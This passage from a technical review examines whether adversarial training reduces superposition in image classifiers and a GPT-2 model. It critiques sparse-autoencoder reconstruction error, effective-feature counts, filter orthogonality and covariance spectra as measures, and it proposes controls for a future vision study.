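- **Match with classes (Q).** This measures how well the clusters correspond to the class labels of the images. It is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if they match perfectly.
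- **Ease of naming (D).** CLIP compares the average vector of each cluster with 1,602 text descriptions. D is the gap between the best and second-best match, averaged over the clusters.

Each score could be above zero by chance. Gupta and Kumar therefore recalculate it on 20 randomized versions of the data, which they call the null, and compute

calibrated score = σ((score − null mean) / null standard deviation)

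where σ is the logistic function. A score at chance level becomes 0.5. The PSI is the product of the three calibrated scores, so it is 0.125 at chance level and close to 1 only if all three scores are well above chance.

They applied the index to the last two stages of a standard ResNet-50, and the later stage scored higher. One of its high-scoring neurons responded to columns and similar vertical structures in about half of its patches and to foliage in the other half. To check that the clusters mattered, they replaced the patch that most activated each of ten high-scoring neurons. A replacement from the same cluster raised the activation, while one from another cluster lowered it.

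The index has problems, however. To randomize the data for S, Gupta and Kumar rotate all the vectors together, but a rotation preserves every distance, so the clusters and S don't change. As described, this step can't show what S would be without clusters. The rankings are also unstable. Using 40 patches instead of 50 produced a neuron ranking that correlated at only about 0.4 with the original, and swapping the text encoder produced D scores that correlated at 0.21. D also doesn't check that the clusters have different names. A neuron that responds only to stripes could get a high PSI if its patches formed one cluster of zebras and another of shirts.

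*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses a simpler score, which divides a neuron's example images into two clusters and measures how far apart the clusters' overall directions are in a space of meanings. *PURE* (2024) also splits the examples into two clusters, but measures how much more alike they are within each cluster than across the whole set. By that measure, a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet stood out as more polysemantic.

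Nobody appears to have published any of these newer scores for both a robust network and a matching standard one. The public ResNet-50 models from Salman and colleagues would be a good place to start because they cover a range of ε. A fair comparison would need to account for the robust models' lower accuracy, and for scores that tend to count one texture found on many objects as several concepts.

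### Fewer meanings without less superposition

Even if such a study found fewer unrelated concepts per neuron, superposition might be unchanged, because adversarial training could have moved the feature directions closer to the neuron axes, as in the example of fur and wheels.

Bau and colleagues tested how much this alignment matters by applying a random rotation to the activations of the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained AlexNet. The rest of the network can undo the rotation before using the activations, so its predictions stay the same. Yet the number of different concepts that the neurons matched fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. The rotation removed most of the matched concepts without changing superposition, and training that turns features towards the axes could have the reverse effect.

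Superposition can also decrease while neurons stay polysemantic. This could happen if a network dropped a third of its features and spread each of the rest over several neurons. *PURE* provides some evidence that superposition and polysemanticity can vary separately in practice. ResNet-34 has only 512 neurons in its second-to-last layer, which should leave less room for features, but its neurons seemed less polysemantic than those of a deeper ResNet with 2,048. This evidence is weak because the networks differ in other ways. To tell whether superposition has decreased or features have only aligned with neurons, researchers need to estimate the feature directions themselves, including those that don't line up with any neuron.

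## What have sparse autoencoders found in robust image classifiers?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can estimate feature directions that don't line up with any neuron, so they give a more direct view of superposition than studies of single neurons. Two 2025 studies used them to compare standard and robust image classifiers, and their results seem to conflict. Gorton and Lewis found that SAEs reconstruct the activations of robust ImageNet networks more accurately than those of standard ones, and interpreted this as a sign of less superposition. Bereska and colleagues estimated how many features each layer uses, mostly in smaller networks on easier tasks, and found that adversarial training can lower or raise the number.

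### Robust ResNets are easier to rebuild

Gorton and Lewis used four of the public ResNet-18 models from Salman and colleagues: one standard model and three trained with L2 limits of 1, 3 and 5. A ResNet-18 processes an image in four stages, each at a lower spatial resolution than the one before. Gorton and Lewis trained SAEs on the output of every stage. Each SAE had eight times as many dictionary entries as its layer had dimensions.

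Before training the SAEs, they standardized the activations using each network's own mean and standard deviation, because a network with smaller activations would otherwise have smaller reconstruction errors for that reason alone. They then trained TopK SAEs that could use 8, 16 or 32 entries per activation. This number has to be the same for all the networks compared, because an SAE can lower its error by using more entries.

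With the same number of entries, SAEs made smaller errors on the more robust networks, and the errors kept shrinking as ε increased, as the superposition explanation predicts. The networks had the same architecture and differed in how they were trained, so adversarial training very likely caused the lower error. Lower error may not mean less superposition, however. Gorton and Lewis could not think of any other change to a network that would have this effect, but at least one is possible, because activations that vary along fewer directions are easier to rebuild whether or not features overlap. Shi and colleagues also point out that this measure differs from the one used in the toy models, where Gorton and Lewis could calculate features per dimension from the weights.

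The robust networks are also less accurate, and a network that is worse at telling classes apart might have simpler activations for that reason alone. One control would be to compare the ε = 3 model with a standard ResNet-18 stopped early in training, when its accuracy was about 53%. Another would be to include the public models with ε from 0.01 to 0.5 and check whether the error starts to fall while accuracy is still close to normal.

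Gorton and Lewis call the networks ResNet-18s but give the widths of their four stages as 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048. A standard ResNet-18 has 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels, and Stevinson and colleagues also give 512 as the width of its final layer. The stated widths match a ResNet-50, which Salman and colleagues released with the same limits. Either the stated widths are wrong or the networks were not ResNet-18s.

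The comparison between values of ε is valid for either architecture, as long as all four networks used the same one. But the last stage's dictionary would have 4,096 entries for a ResNet-18 and 16,384 for a ResNet-50, so anyone who wants to repeat the experiment or convert its results into features per dimension needs to know which was used.

### Attacked images activate more dictionary entries

Gorton and Lewis also counted how many dictionary entries were active on ordinary and attacked images. They attacked the images with PGD and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step. The counts must come from the SAEs they trained with an L1 penalty, since a TopK SAE has a fixed limit on active entries. The table gives the average number of active entries over 100,000 images per condition.

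| Layer | Ordinary images | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

PGD raised the number of active entries in the last stage from 126 to 351, a factor of 2.8. Gorton and Lewis had expected an increase, since an attack that exploits interference should activate many features at once. The text of their paper mentions increases of up to four times, but that figure may predate the correction of a plotting error that had exaggerated the difference.

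The FGSM counts don't follow this pattern. FGSM images activated 28% more entries than ordinary images after the first convolution, but only 2% more in the last stage. One-step attacks like FGSM usually fool standard networks too, so these images may have changed the predicted labels without activating many extra entries in the last stage.

Unfamiliarity could also explain the PGD result. An SAE trained on photographs may need many entries to fit an unusual activation, and PGD is especially likely to produce unusual activations because it keeps raising the loss even after the label has changed. Researchers could separate unfamiliarity from interference by counting active entries on other unusual inputs, such as photographs with heavy random noise or images from a very different dataset. Interference would be a better explanation if attacked images activated more entries than other images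 that the SAE reconstructs equally badly.

### Counting effective features

Reconstruction error doesn't say how many features a layer has. Bereska and colleagues tried to estimate the number. They run many images through a network and an SAE, and add up how strongly each dictionary entry activates. The usage share of entry i is

pᵢ = (total activity of entry i) / (total activity of all entries)

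From these shares they compute the entropy H(p), which is higher when the activity is spread more evenly over more entries, and then the number of effective features F:

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

F = exp(H(p))

Their measure of superposition is F/N, where N is the number of neurons in the layer. In a convolutional layer, N is the number of channels, and each position in an image counts as a separate sample.

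Suppose an SAE uses four entries. If each accounts for a quarter of the activity, F is 4. If one accounts for 70% and the others for 10% each, the entropy is 0.94 and F is 2.6. In a layer with two neurons, F/N would be 2 in the first case and 1.3 in the second. Ecologists use the same formula to estimate the effective number of species in a habitat, so that rare species count less than common ones.

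Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference. Under this interpretation, a layer is in superposition when F/N is above 1. The formula includes the usage shares but not the angles between feature directions, so the interpretation depends on assumptions about what the SAE has found.

They tested the measure on 100 toy models that compress 20 features into five neurons. The true features of a toy model are known, so they could calculate a reference value from the weights. They then trained SAEs with 40 entries on the models' activations and estimated superposition from the SAEs alone. The estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with the reference values. When applied to the SAEs' weights, the weight-based measure that Gorton and Lewis used in their toy models gave values between 0.1 and 0.7, but the expected values were between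 1 and 4.

The test covers data ranging from dense to very sparse, but not adversarial training. Gorton and Lewis's toy models would be a good additional test, because adversarial training is known to reduce superposition in them.

The count also depends on the SAE's settings. Bereska and colleagues tested this on networks with 64 hidden neurons that had learned a simple logical task. With an L1 penalty of at least 0.1, the number of effective features levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a penalty of 0.01, the number kept rising because the SAE split single features into ever finer ones. They therefore recommend using the measure to compare networks under identical settings, not as a literal count of features.

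### Adversarial training can add features

Bereska and colleagues tested the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition. They trained networks with ε = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, then trained a separate SAE on each layer. Each SAE had four times as many entries as the layer had neurons, and an L1 penalty of 0.1. They measured effective features on clean images and on images attacked at the strength used in training.

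The simpler experiments used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of small pictures of clothing. The networks had to tell apart two, three, five or ten classes, with more classes making the task harder. With two classes, adversarial training increased the number of effective features, up to twice that of the standard network. With ten classes, it reduced the number by up to 60%, and the largest reductions were mostly in early layers. The reductions tended to be larger on Fashion-MNIST, which is harder than MNIST.

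With three classes, the number of features rose at ε = 0.1 and then fell at ε = 0.3. Bereska and colleagues can't explain this. Their statistical analysis fits a straight line to the number of features as ε increases, which can't represent a rise followed by a fall.

Bereska and colleagues varied capacity in networks with a single hidden layer. Adversarial training reduced the number of features on every task in networks with 8 hidden neurons or 8 convolutional filters. It increased the number in networks with 512 neurons or 64 filters, even with ten classes. The researchers describe two regimes. In the scarcity regime, a hard task and a small network cause adversarial training to remove features. In the abundance regime, an easy task and a large network leave room for extra features that help defend against attacks.

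In the ResNet-18 experiments on CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced the number of effective features by up to half in the first convolution and first stage, hardly changed it in the second stage, and increased it up to fourfold in the third and fourth. When the researchers made the network a quarter as wide, the late increases disappeared and the early losses became smaller. They suggest that adversarial training removes features from early layers because attackers can easily exploit the low-level image statistics there, whereas later layers can safely add features related to meaning.

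They also calculated one average slope per network, and this average rose steeply with width. However, it weights each layer by its number of parameters, and the last stage of an ordinary ResNet-18 contains about three quarters of them. The average therefore mostly reflects the last stage and gives little information about the early losses.

A fourfold increase in effective features doesn't necessarily produce superposition. The dictionary has four times as many entries as there are neurons, so the number of effective features, F, can't exceed 4N. If F grew fourfold in some layer, it must have started at or below N, which means that layer of the standard network was not in superposition by Bereska and colleagues' own definition. Adversarial training might have taken it from 0.25 effective features per channel to 1, which would leave it without superposition, or from 1 to 4. We can't tell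 which from the plots, because the researchers plotted the numbers relative to the standard network. They also advise against reading the counts literally, and that caution applies to the threshold of 1 as well.

These results are still a problem for the simple version of the superposition explanation, which predicts fewer features in robust networks. But their evidence that adversarial training can make a layer use more features is stronger than their evidence that it can make those features interfere more.

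### How strong were the attacks?

Bereska and colleagues don't state which norm their ε refers to. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, their attack took 40 steps of 0.01, which are common settings for an L∞ limit of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, it took ten steps of 2/255. Those steps can change a pixel value by at most 20/255, or about 0.078, so an attack that started at the original image could not reach even the smallest stated limit of 0.1.

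The reported slopes don't fit these limits either. For the widest ResNet-18, the number of features grew by nearly 80 times its original value per unit of ε. At ε = 0.3, that would mean growth by a factor of

1 + 80 × 0.3 = 25

This is far above the reported maximum of four, and above what the dictionary allows if the original network used at least one effective feature for every six channels. Regular adversarial training uses limits of up to 8/255, or about 0.031, according to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025). With that limit, the growth would be

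1 + 80 × 0.031 ≈ 3.5

which fits the reported results much better. The CIFAR-10 networks were therefore probably trained with limits of about this size, despite the values of 0.1 to 0.3 in the description.

If the limits really were that large, the networks may have stopped working properly. An L∞ limit of 0.1 is more than three times 8/255, and even at 8/255 the adversarially trained ResNet-18 in Ganz and colleagues' comparison classified only 38% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. Bereska and colleagues report no accuracies for their robust networks, so readers can't check whether those networks still worked.

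Missing accuracies are also a problem for the smallest networks, because robustness takes extra capacity. A network with eight hidden neurons, trained against strong attacks, might learn to recognize only a few of the classes and would then need fewer features. This would look like the scarcity regime but would be little evidence about robust networks that classify accurately.

### Can both studies be right?

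The two studies differ in almost every way that could matter. The table compares Gorton and Lewis's main experiment with Bereska and colleagues' ResNet experiments.

| | Gorton and Lewis | Bereska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | CIFAR-10, 10 classes |
| Network | ResNet-18, one width | ResNet-18, a quarter to twice the base width |
| Attack during training | L2, ε = 1, 3 and 5 | Norm not stated, ε given as 0.1 to 0.3 |
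| Dictionary | 8 entries per dimension | 4 entries per channel |
| Sparsity | 8, 16 or 32 active entries | L1 penalty of 0.1 |
| Quantity measured | Reconstruction error | Effective features |
| Effect of adversarial training | Lower error | Fewer features in early stages, more in late ones |

Two regimes could reconcile them. The last stage of an ordinary ResNet-18 has about two classes per dimension on ImageNet, but only one class for every 51 dimensions on CIFAR-10. If adversarial training removes features when the task is hard and capacity is limited, it should remove them on ImageNet. The wider public models lose less accuracy, which also suggests that the ResNet-18 was short of capacity.

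This explanation is plausible, but it was made after the fact. Bereska and colleagues never tested more than ten classes and give no formula for the point at which gains turn into losses, so nobody could have used their results to predict which regime an ImageNet ResNet-18 belongs to. They also saw early and late stages change in opposite directions, whereas Gorton and Lewis describe the fall in error as consistent and mention no such split.

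The conflict might also come from the measures. Consider two layers with 100 neurons each:

- Layer A has 100 features, each with its own neuron, and 20 of them are equally active on any given image. A TopK SAE that can use eight entries has to leave out 12 features, so 60% of the squared length of the activation remains unexplained.
- Layer B has 400 features that share the 100 neurons, but only eight are active at a time. If the SAE picks the right eight entries, it can rebuild the activation exactly.

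If each layer uses all its features equally, F/N is 1 for A and 4 for B. Layer B therefore has more superposition by this measure, but its reconstruction error is lower. Adversarial training that turned A into B would produce both published results.

Researchers could find out which explanation is right by calculating both reconstruction error and the number of effective features for all the public ResNet-50s, which come in three widths. If the regimes explain the conflict, adversarial training should remove features from the narrowest network and remove fewer, or even add some, in the widest. If the measures explain it, the number of effective features might rise in the same layers where the error falls.

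### A matched comparison in a language model

Nobody appears to have published a newer SAE comparison of standard and adversarially trained vision models. In August 2026, Elimadi still listed testing with SAEs on real models as the natural next step after work on toy models. A follow-up paper, *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026), took this step with a language model. It compared standard and adversarially trained versions of GPT-2 Small, an older model with 124 million parameters.

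Both versions started from the same trained network and were then trained on the same billion tokens of text in the same order. Half of the robust version's training loss came from attacked inputs. An attacker can't change a word slightly, so the attack changed the vectors that represent the words inside the network. With this training, a ten-step attack increased the loss by 0.36 instead of 1.64.

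Elimadi trained matching SAEs on a layer with 768 dimensions, using 12,288 dictionary entries and an average of 32 active entries per token. The reconstruction error was 2.65% lower for the robust model, a difference much larger than the variation between repeated runs. With normalized activations, the error was 12% lower in a single pair of SAEs. The direction of the effect agrees with Gorton and Lewis, but its size depends on how researchers scale the activations.

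The study also compared the robust and standard models on a task they performed almost equally well, which Gorton and Lewis couldn't do with the public ResNets. The task was to complete a sentence about two people with the right name. Both models chose the right name over the wrong one more than 99% of the time, but the robust model had 1,196 dictionary entries active at the relevant words, while the standard model had 1,612. On this task, at least, worse performance can't explain the robust model's smaller number of active features.

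It isn't clear how much of this applies to images. The attack changed word vectors rather than pixels, and the robust version was a modified standard model, whereas Salman and colleagues trained their robust ResNets from scratch. The variance across directions also decays faster in the more robust language models, so their activations may be simpler without having fewer overlapping features.

### Training on blur and noise

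*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (Gao, Agarwal and colleagues, June 2026) seems at first to contradict the idea that robustness changes a network's features. The researchers fine-tuned copies of an ImageNet-trained vision transformer on 10,000 blurred or noisy photographs. Accuracy on blurred images rose from 65% for the original model to 75% for the copy fine-tuned on the strongest blur. Training on blur hardly helped with noise, or vice versa, and accuracy on unaltered images barely changed.

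The researchers then trained SAEs on the second-to-last transformer layer, using both clean and corrupted images. They compared the SAE activations for each image with those for its corrupted copy. The distribution of similarities was nearly the same in the fine-tuned model as in the original. If fine-tuning had taught the layer to ignore blur, the two sets of activations should have become more similar. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the better accuracy may not come from fundamental changes in what the model represents.

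They call this adversarial training, but blur and random noise are not worst-case attacks, because they aren't tailored to the network as an attacker's changes are. A blur filter, for example, does the same thing to every image, whatever the network's weights are.

The difference matters for superposition. In the earlier example, an attacker shifts the snout readout by 1 by raising 100 features, each with an overlap of 0.1, by 0.1. If random noise changes each feature by the same amount but raises some and lowers others, most of the interference cancels, and the typical shift is only

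√100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1

Fine-tuning on noise therefore puts much less pressure on a network to reduce overlap than adversarial training does. Noise can still contribute to robustness, as it does in Kaur and colleagues' smoothed networks.

The measurement would also miss many changes in superposition, because the similarity between the activations for a clean image and its corrupted copy doesn't show how many features a layer has or how much they overlap. The results are useful evidence about how corruption changes activations, but they neither support nor contradict what Gorton and Lewis found.

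### Are the dictionary features easier to understand?

Neither Gorton and Lewis nor Bereska and colleagues measured whether people understood the SAE features of robust networks better. Features can be few and easy to reconstruct but still unfamiliar to people.

Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training doesn't always reduce the number of features, so having fewer features can't explain why robust networks in general would be easier to interpret. They suggest that adversarial training might replace unreadable shortcuts with richer features closer to the ones people use. Alternatively, robust networks might be easier to interpret only in the scarcity regime. Their measure can't distinguish between these possibilities.

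Bereska and colleagues' experiments with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, are another reason not to equate fewer features with clearer neurons. Dropout reduced the number of effective features by up to half, even though it can make neurons more polysemantic by spreading each feature over several of them. The researchers suggest that this redundancy uses up capacity and leaves room for fewer features. They didn't measure polysemanticity, but a network could plausibly have less superposition and also have neurons that are harder to interpret.

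Elimadi's language model study tested whether simpler activations make a network easier to reverse-engineer, though it also didn't involve human readers. It measured how many connections between components are needed to reproduce the model's behaviour on the task with names. The robust model needed 2,000 connections to recover 95% of the behaviour, while the standard model needed 16,000. But to recover only 70%, the robust model needed 1,000 and the standard model 512. A lower SAE error therefore did not always mean a simpler mechanism.

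For image classifiers, the most direct test would use the description and prediction tasks from *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. Researchers could train SAEs with the same dictionary size and sparsity on a standard and a robust ResNet-50, then show people the features without telling them which network each came from. Including the wider ResNet-50s would show whether any advantage depends on the network having lost features.

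## Do these measurements really measure superposition?

Researchers have compared SAE reconstruction error and the number of effective features across standard and robust image classifiers. Neither is calculated from the overlap between feature directions, and both can change a lot even in a layer whose features are all perpendicular.

### Two counterexamples with perpendicular features

Gorton and Lewis had no hypothesis for what could lower SAE error besides less superposition. Another possible cause is the number of features active at the same time.

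A layer with 100 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions has no superposition. Suppose an SAE's dictionary contains exactly these directions, and the SAE can use up to 16 of them per activation. If eight features are active on each image, its error is zero. If 40 are equally active, it leaves out 24 and misses 24/40, or 60%, of the activation's squared length.

If adversarial training reduced the number of active features from 40 to 30, the error would fall from 60% to 14/30, or 47%, even if no feature's direction changed. This could easily happen if the training removed faint responses to small pixel patterns. Standardizing the activations, as Gorton and Lewis did, would not correct for this, because the error is already a share of the total.

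Gorton and Lewis's own counts suggest that their SAEs were in this range. Their L1 SAEs used an average of 33 to 126 entries on ordinary images, depending on the layer, but the TopK SAEs in the comparison of networks could use only 8, 16 or 32. If the L1 counts are even roughly right, every TopK SAE had too few entries, and its error would depend on how many features were active. Gorton and Lewis mention that more active features raise the error, but they treat this only as a consequence of superposition.

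Raising the limit would help separate the two explanations. In the example, the gap disappears once the SAE can use 40 entries. If directions overlap, some error will usually remain, because the encoder computes all the entries in one step and can register interference as activity. The limit must stay well below the number of dimensions, though, since 100 independent directions can rebuild any activation in a 100-dimensional layer.

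The number of effective features, F, has a similar problem. If an SAE finds the same 100 perpendicular features and they are all equally active on average, F is 100. Now suppose that ten of them account for 90% of the activity and the other 90 for the remaining 10%, evenly within each group. Each of the ten has a share of 0.09 and each of the 90 a share of about 0.0011, so

H = −0.9 × ln(0.09) − 0.1 × ln(0.0011) ≈ 2.85

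and F = exp(2.85) ≈ 17. The layer still has 100 perpendicular features, but F has fallen by 83%.

Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference. In this example, that number is 100, not 17. If the features can occur in any combination, each needs its own perpendicular direction, however rarely it is active. The interpretation relies on Shannon's source coding theorem, which limits how compactly one can encode a stream of symbols. Those symbols arrive one at a time, whereas a layer can represent many features at once.

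F can also miss superposition. Bereska and colleagues describe a network with 1,000 interpretable features but only 50 effective ones, because most of the 1,000 are rarely active. If its layer had 100 neurons, F/N would be 0.5, which they would count as no superposition, even though 1,000 directions can't all be perpendicular in 100 dimensions. In toy models, networks pack rare features most densely, so a measure that gives these features little weight leaves out much of what researchers mean by superposition.

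### How the researchers answer

Gorton and Lewis anticipate that someone will propose another explanation. In a footnote that appeals to the philosopher Karl Popper, they argue that their hypothesis should still get credit for predicting a surprising result. This is fair, because the explanation based on active features came later. But the hypothesis deserves less credit if a rival theory would have led to the same prediction. Anyone who thought adversarial training makes a network ignore many input patterns could also have expected fewer active features and therefore a lower error.

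Bereska and colleagues describe F as the effective size of the alphabet that a network uses internally. They advise comparing networks only under identical SAE settings, which prevents some mistakes, such as comparing a network whose SAE splits features finely with one whose SAE doesn't. But this advice doesn't resolve the counterexample, where the same SAE with a perfect dictionary gives an F of 100 for one layer and 17 for the other. The comparison correctly shows that activity is more concentrated in the second layer, but it doesn't measure overlap.

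The measure has some support beyond the toy models. Bereska and colleagues compressed small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences. As they removed dimensions, F/N in the reversal model rose from about 0.3 towards 1. Further compression damaged performance instead of pushing the ratio above 1, and the sorting model behaved the same way. Features in these tasks are active too consistently for a network to store them in superposition, so a measure of capacity should behave roughly like this. This is good evidence for F when features are about equally active, but image features probably differ much more in how often they appear.

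### Other influences on SAE results

Training choices unrelated to robustness can also change what an SAE finds. *Weight Decay Shapes Representation Geometry* (2026) reports on 64 small vision transformers trained to recognize traffic signs with different settings. Weight decay affected the SAEs more than any other setting did. The SAEs kept reusing the same small set of entries when weight decay was below about 0.01, but used a diverse set when it was higher. Such a change would probably raise F sharply, even without adversarial training.

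Salman and colleagues trained their standard and robust networks with the same recipe, so a difference in weight decay settings probably doesn't explain Gorton and Lewis's result. But the same setting may affect the two kinds of network differently, because weight decay is balanced against the training loss, which adversarial training changes.

In *ViSAEBench*, Gohil, Sheng and Feng trained 60 SAEs on ImageNet activations from five vision transformers, which had been trained in four different ways. The choice of transformer accounted for more than 90% of the variation on three of their seven metrics, and more than 60% on five. Large differences in SAE results between differently trained networks are therefore normal. Only reconstruction error depended mainly on the SAE's own settings. But it matched so poorly with how well the SAEs preserved performance on other tasks that the researchers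 advise against comparing vision SAEs by reconstruction error alone.

An SAE's dictionary also depends on the random seed used to initialize it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched each entry in one dictionary with an entry in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. An entry counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

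In Pythia 160M, a small language model, the two SAEs shared 42% of their entries. In the larger Llama 3 8B, they shared 30%. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the entries in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. Agreement was lower with larger dictionaries, and lower for TopK SAEs than for those with an L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up activation space in a useful way but does not give a complete list of the features the network uses.

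Dependence on the seed matters most when measuring overlap from an SAE's dictionary. If more than half of the directions change with the seed, the angles between them may reflect the SAE more than the network. It is also harder to tell which features adversarial training has removed, since even two SAEs trained on the same network would differ in many of their features.

Totals such as reconstruction error can be much more stable. In Elimadi's language model study, the error varied across three seeds by about 0.2% for the standard model and 0.1% for the robust one. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* may explain this. It reports that features that reappear across seeds account for most of the reconstruction, while the others tend to lie in the same low-dimensional subspaces each time. For example, two SAEs can cover the same plane in activation space with different directions.

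### Angles between convolution filters

Researchers can also look for overlap in a network's weights, without an SAE. Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*, compared 71 public robust networks with standard networks of the same architectures. Each channel in a convolutional layer has a filterbank, which is the list of weights it applies to the layer below. They scaled every filterbank to length 1 and calculated for each layer

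orthogonality = 1 − (average absolute cosine between two filterbanks)

This measure is 1 if all the filterbanks are perpendicular and 0 if they are all parallel. In robust networks, it rose with depth through almost the whole network, while in standard networks it eventually fell. The difference was largest for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and shrank with more complex datasets. The ImageNet results were less conclusive, because there were few networks to compare and the standard ones already scored close to the maximum. Those standard networks also came from a public library, so their training may have differed from the robust networks' training in other ways.

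The result sounds like direct evidence of less superposition, but a filterbank isn't a feature direction. It determines which pattern in the layer below activates a channel, whereas a feature direction describes how the property appears across all the channels of a layer. Two small examples show how the angles can differ. Both use a layer with two channels that reads another layer with two channels, and ignore the activation function:

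- Suppose the lower layer has three features at 120 degrees to one another. The filterbanks (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, so orthogonality is 1. But they copy the activations unchanged, and the three features still overlap.
- Suppose the lower layer has only two features, fur at (1, 0) and wheels at (0, 1). The filterbanks (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) have a cosine of 0.8, so orthogonality is 0.2. Yet the new layer has two features in two dimensions, which means no superposition.

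Real filterbanks also have more than enough weights to be perpendicular to one another. A filterbank that applies 3-by-3 filters to 512 channels has 4,608 weights, so all 512 filterbanks in such a layer can be perpendicular, however many features there are.

Filters could even become more orthogonal while the number of features increases. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that standard networks leave part of their capacity unused on simple datasets, and that adversarial training makes them use it. This would fit the increase in effective features that Bereska and colleagues found in the late stages of CIFAR-10 networks. Gavrikov and Keuper also point out that standard ImageNet networks have high-quality filters without being robust, so good filters are not enough for robustness.

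The final layer is an exception, because its rows of weights are themselves the class directions that Stevinson and colleagues studied.

### The closest controlled comparison

The best-controlled SAE comparison so far is Elimadi's September 2026 study of GPT-2 models. The standard and robust versions had the same starting network, text, optimizer, learning rates and weight decay (0.1), so the weight decay setting and the choice of data are unlikely to have caused the 2.65% fall in SAE error.

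Elimadi trained six robust models with different attack sizes and different shares of attacked text. All six had a lower SAE error than the standard model. In another pair of models, trained on a different collection of text, the robust model's error was also lower, but only by about 1%.

Elimadi also compared the models' circuits at several levels of faithfulness. A circuit is the subset of connections needed to choose the right name. Its faithfulness is the share of the full network's behaviour that it recovers when the other connections carry signals from a sentence with the names swapped. The table gives the number of connections at which each model's circuit first reached each level.

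| Faithfulness | Standard GPT-2 | Robust GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The robust model had a smaller circuit only at 90% and 95%. The advantage at those levels appeared in all the robust models and with the second collection of text, so it is probably real for this task. Its exact size is less certain, because Elimadi tried only a fixed list of circuit sizes, each up to about twice the previous one, and searched for a circuit once per model using 200 prompts. Faithfulness also didn't rise steadily with circuit size. The robust model recovered 97% of the behaviour with 2,000 connections but 92% with 4,000.

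The circuit results don't show whether superposition fell, because a circuit's size depends on which components pass information to each other, not on the angles between features within a layer.

### Could the covariance spectrum explain the lower error?

To check that the SAEs had not produced the result by themselves, Elimadi also measured how activations vary without using an SAE. The covariance spectrum of a layer lists the variance along each of its main directions, from largest to smallest. Elimadi fitted a power law to it, in which the variance of the i-th direction is proportional to

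i^(−α)

A larger α means the variance falls faster and is more concentrated in a few directions. In the layer with the SAEs, α rose from 0.807 in the standard model to 0.838 in the most robust one.

Elimadi presents this as confirmation that the robust model has simpler representations. The result does rule out a quirk of SAE training. But the lower SAE error could also have another explanation, because activations that vary along fewer directions are easier to reconstruct with a limited number of entries.

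A rough calculation shows that this effect could be large enough to explain the 2.65% lower error that Elimadi measured in the robust model. Suppose the power law held for all 768 directions in the layer. Keeping only the 32 with the most variance would leave 60.7% of the variance unexplained in the standard model and 58.1% in the robust one, so the robust model's error would be about 4% lower. The calculation uses no information about features. It is only an illustration, because Elimadi fitted the power law without the five largest directions, and an SAE uses different entries for each token rather than the same 32. The calculation also can't account for the 12% difference that Elimadi found after normalizing the activations.

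Elimadi's figures for all seven models also suggest that SAE error depends at least partly on how concentrated the variance is, though so few closely related models can't settle the question. The participation ratio, a second summary of the spectrum, is the number of directions that would give the same concentration of variance if they shared it equally. It fell from 3.82 in the standard model to 3.72 in the most robust one. Across the seven models, its correlation with SAE error is 0.94, while the correlation between α and SAE error is weaker, at −0.64. The model with the lowest SAE error also had the lowest participation ratio, but it wasn't the most robust.

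The spectrum and superposition explanations could both be right. If adversarial training removed features that mainly used low-variance directions, the spectrum would fall faster because the layer had fewer features. The spectrum alone can't show whether this happened. A layer with 100 perpendicular features and one with 400 overlapping features spread evenly over 100 dimensions can have the same spectrum, with equal variance in every direction.

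Bereska and colleagues ran into the same limit when they tried to use covariance to find dictionary entries that always occur together. The covariance of a layer with N neurons has at most N independent directions, so it can't show how many features beyond N are present.

### Controls for a vision study

A convincing study of image classifiers would start with one trained ImageNet network and continue training two copies on the same images, in the same order and with the same weight decay, attacking only one copy. The robust copy would probably lose accuracy, so the study would also need a standard network of similar accuracy. It should then include several checks on the SAE measurements:

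- Train SAEs with a range of limits on active entries, including some above the estimated number of active features. Repeat each with several seeds, and report the error as a share of the variance.
- Train the same SAEs on random vectors drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as each network's activations. These vectors have the network's spectrum but no sparse features. If the gap between the robust and standard versions is just as large for them, the spectrum is enough to explain it.
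- Train SAEs on networks with random weights too. Heap and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, recommend such baselines as a routine check, because good scores on common SAE metrics don't guarantee that an SAE has found features the network learned.
- Apply each measure to standard networks that differ only in the width of one layer, with enough classes that the narrower versions have to make class directions overlap. A measure of superposition should rise as the layer gets narrower. If it doesn't, a fall after adversarial training means little.

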